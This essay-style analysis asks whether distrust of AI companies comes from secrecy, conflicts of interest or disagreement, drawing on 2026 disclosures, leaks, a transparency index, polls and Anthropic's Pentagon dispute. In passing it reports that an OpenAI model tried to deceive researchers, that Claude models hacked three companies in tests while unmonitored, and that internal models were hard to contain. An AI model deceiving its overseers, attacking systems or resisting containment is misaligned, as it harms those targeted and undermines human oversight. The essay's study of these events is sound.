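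The latest of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, so OpenAI had published it within ten days, a large improvement on the summer. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the 19 are nearly all the cases or a small fraction, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI chooses what to include. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events and should be expanded.

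Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, gave the clearest example of distrust caused by missing evidence. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters in late September (Gioino 2026, in *We can't trust them completely*). Companies often run their strongest models internally with safeguards switched off, so the safety tests they publish may not reflect how the models are used. Anthropic had admitted that its Claude models were running without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests. Chan had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so his distrust probably doesn't come from hostility to the companies. Better information about internal use could plausibly raise or lower his trust.

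### Unreleased models

OpenAI was more open about slowing down. In August Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi noted that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. So OpenAI had already begun, on a small scale, to do what Sacks dared it to do in September.

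On 28 September, sixteen days after the dare, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had reportedly tried to deceive researchers. Giving up a release costs money, so the decision is limited evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted rules only to hold back its competitors. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since one that deceives its users would be a bad product.

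A more worrying leak came in November, when Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

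Secrecy cannot explain why employees who had seen the evidence lost confidence. If their account is right, publishing the test results would probably lower public trust in the companies, and it should. Outsiders learned from the leak that well-informed people were afraid, but not which tests had frightened them, so someone who already suspected the companies of exaggerating danger for publicity could dismiss the leak too.

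### Whether the most secretive companies are the least trusted

If secrecy were the main cause of distrust, companies that publish more should face less of it. The best measure of openness among AI developers is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies out of 100 on whether they disclose such things as their training data, computing power, safety tests and the effects of their products.

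The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Musk's xAI and China's DeepSeek. They also had to collect the information on six companies, including Anthropic, while others prepared their own reports. But some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29, about half its score, while Anthropic lost 5.

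The index scores do not match the pattern of distrust very well. IBM scored 95, but it sells mainly to businesses and was not asking anyone to slow down. xAI scored 14, yet Sacks addressed his challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic, both in the middle group. Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, plus other information, but critics still singled it out for accusations of regulatory capture. Meta had become much less open, but that played little part in the argument over Zuckerberg's opposition to a slowdown. People seem to have been reacting to what each company wanted rather than to how much it published. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers so few companies, and the index measures disclosure about models, not whether a company admits its mistakes.

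In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of any of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none. The researchers estimated that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 70). Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment.

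The sample includes only publicly listed companies, which leaves out some developers of the most capable models. It therefore provides little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leaders often talk about misalignment and are distrusted partly because they do. It does show a gap in what large companies are willing to discuss, since almost none acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in the hands of those who control it. That possibility worried Baker, who wrote, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence."

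The opinion polls that Austin cites from that autumn are less helpful because they asked about policy, not trust. In one, 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. In another, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. People might support these measures because they believe safety advocates or because they distrust the companies. Still, most of the public wanted something similar to the September proposals, so the investors and officials who rejected them did not represent majority opinion.

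### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American military shows that an organisation can state its position plainly and lose a partner because of it. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

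The Pentagon knew Anthropic's two conditions and objected to them. The government did not accept that a supplier's principles should limit a military customer. If the California court was right, the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking, so the company's openness made matters worse.

Uncertainty about Anthropic's future conduct still played some part. The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Publishing today's conditions cannot settle a customer's fear that a supplier might change a product in the middle of an operation. Technical controls that prevented changes without the customer's consent might have eased this fear, but they would not have resolved the disagreement about weapons and surveillance.

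### Evidence that would separate the causes

Secrecy explains a good deal of the anger in Canberra and Congress, where officials complained about what OpenAI had failed to tell them. Conflict of interest and disagreement explain more of the reaction to the September proposals than secrecy does. Many of those critics already knew the facts they objected to, and Baker rejected the proposals despite believing that Amodei was sincere. Safety advocates had faced similar distrust since 2023, when many people blamed effective altruism for Altman's dismissal.

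These causes also reinforce each other. People who know that a company stands to gain from a rule will read more into what it doesn't disclose, and people who dislike a proposal have a reason to look for both self-interest and secrecy.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than the events of 2026 can. Researchers could describe an organisation that makes a recommendation about AI and vary three facts at random: whether it publishes its reasons, whether it owns shares in an AI company, and whether it recommends going slower or faster. They would then ask participants whether the organisation is honest and, separately, whether the government should follow its advice. If secrecy is the main problem, publishing reasons should raise the honesty ratings whether or not the organisation owns shares. If the conflict of interest matters most, publishing reasons should raise the ratings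 very little for an organisation that owns shares. If the distrust comes mostly from disagreement with the advice, participants should rate an organisation as more honest when it recommends what they already wanted.

Ordinary participants may not react as a senator or an investor would, so the later behaviour of the actual critics matters too. Sacks dared the companies to slow down on their own. If a company gives up a valuable release and he still calls every proposal regulatory capture, he probably objects to slowing down at all. The test for governments would be how they react if OpenAI reports a future break-in of similar seriousness within days to an official who can act on it. If Australia is just as angry, the 29 days of silence mattered less than Albanese's complaint suggested.
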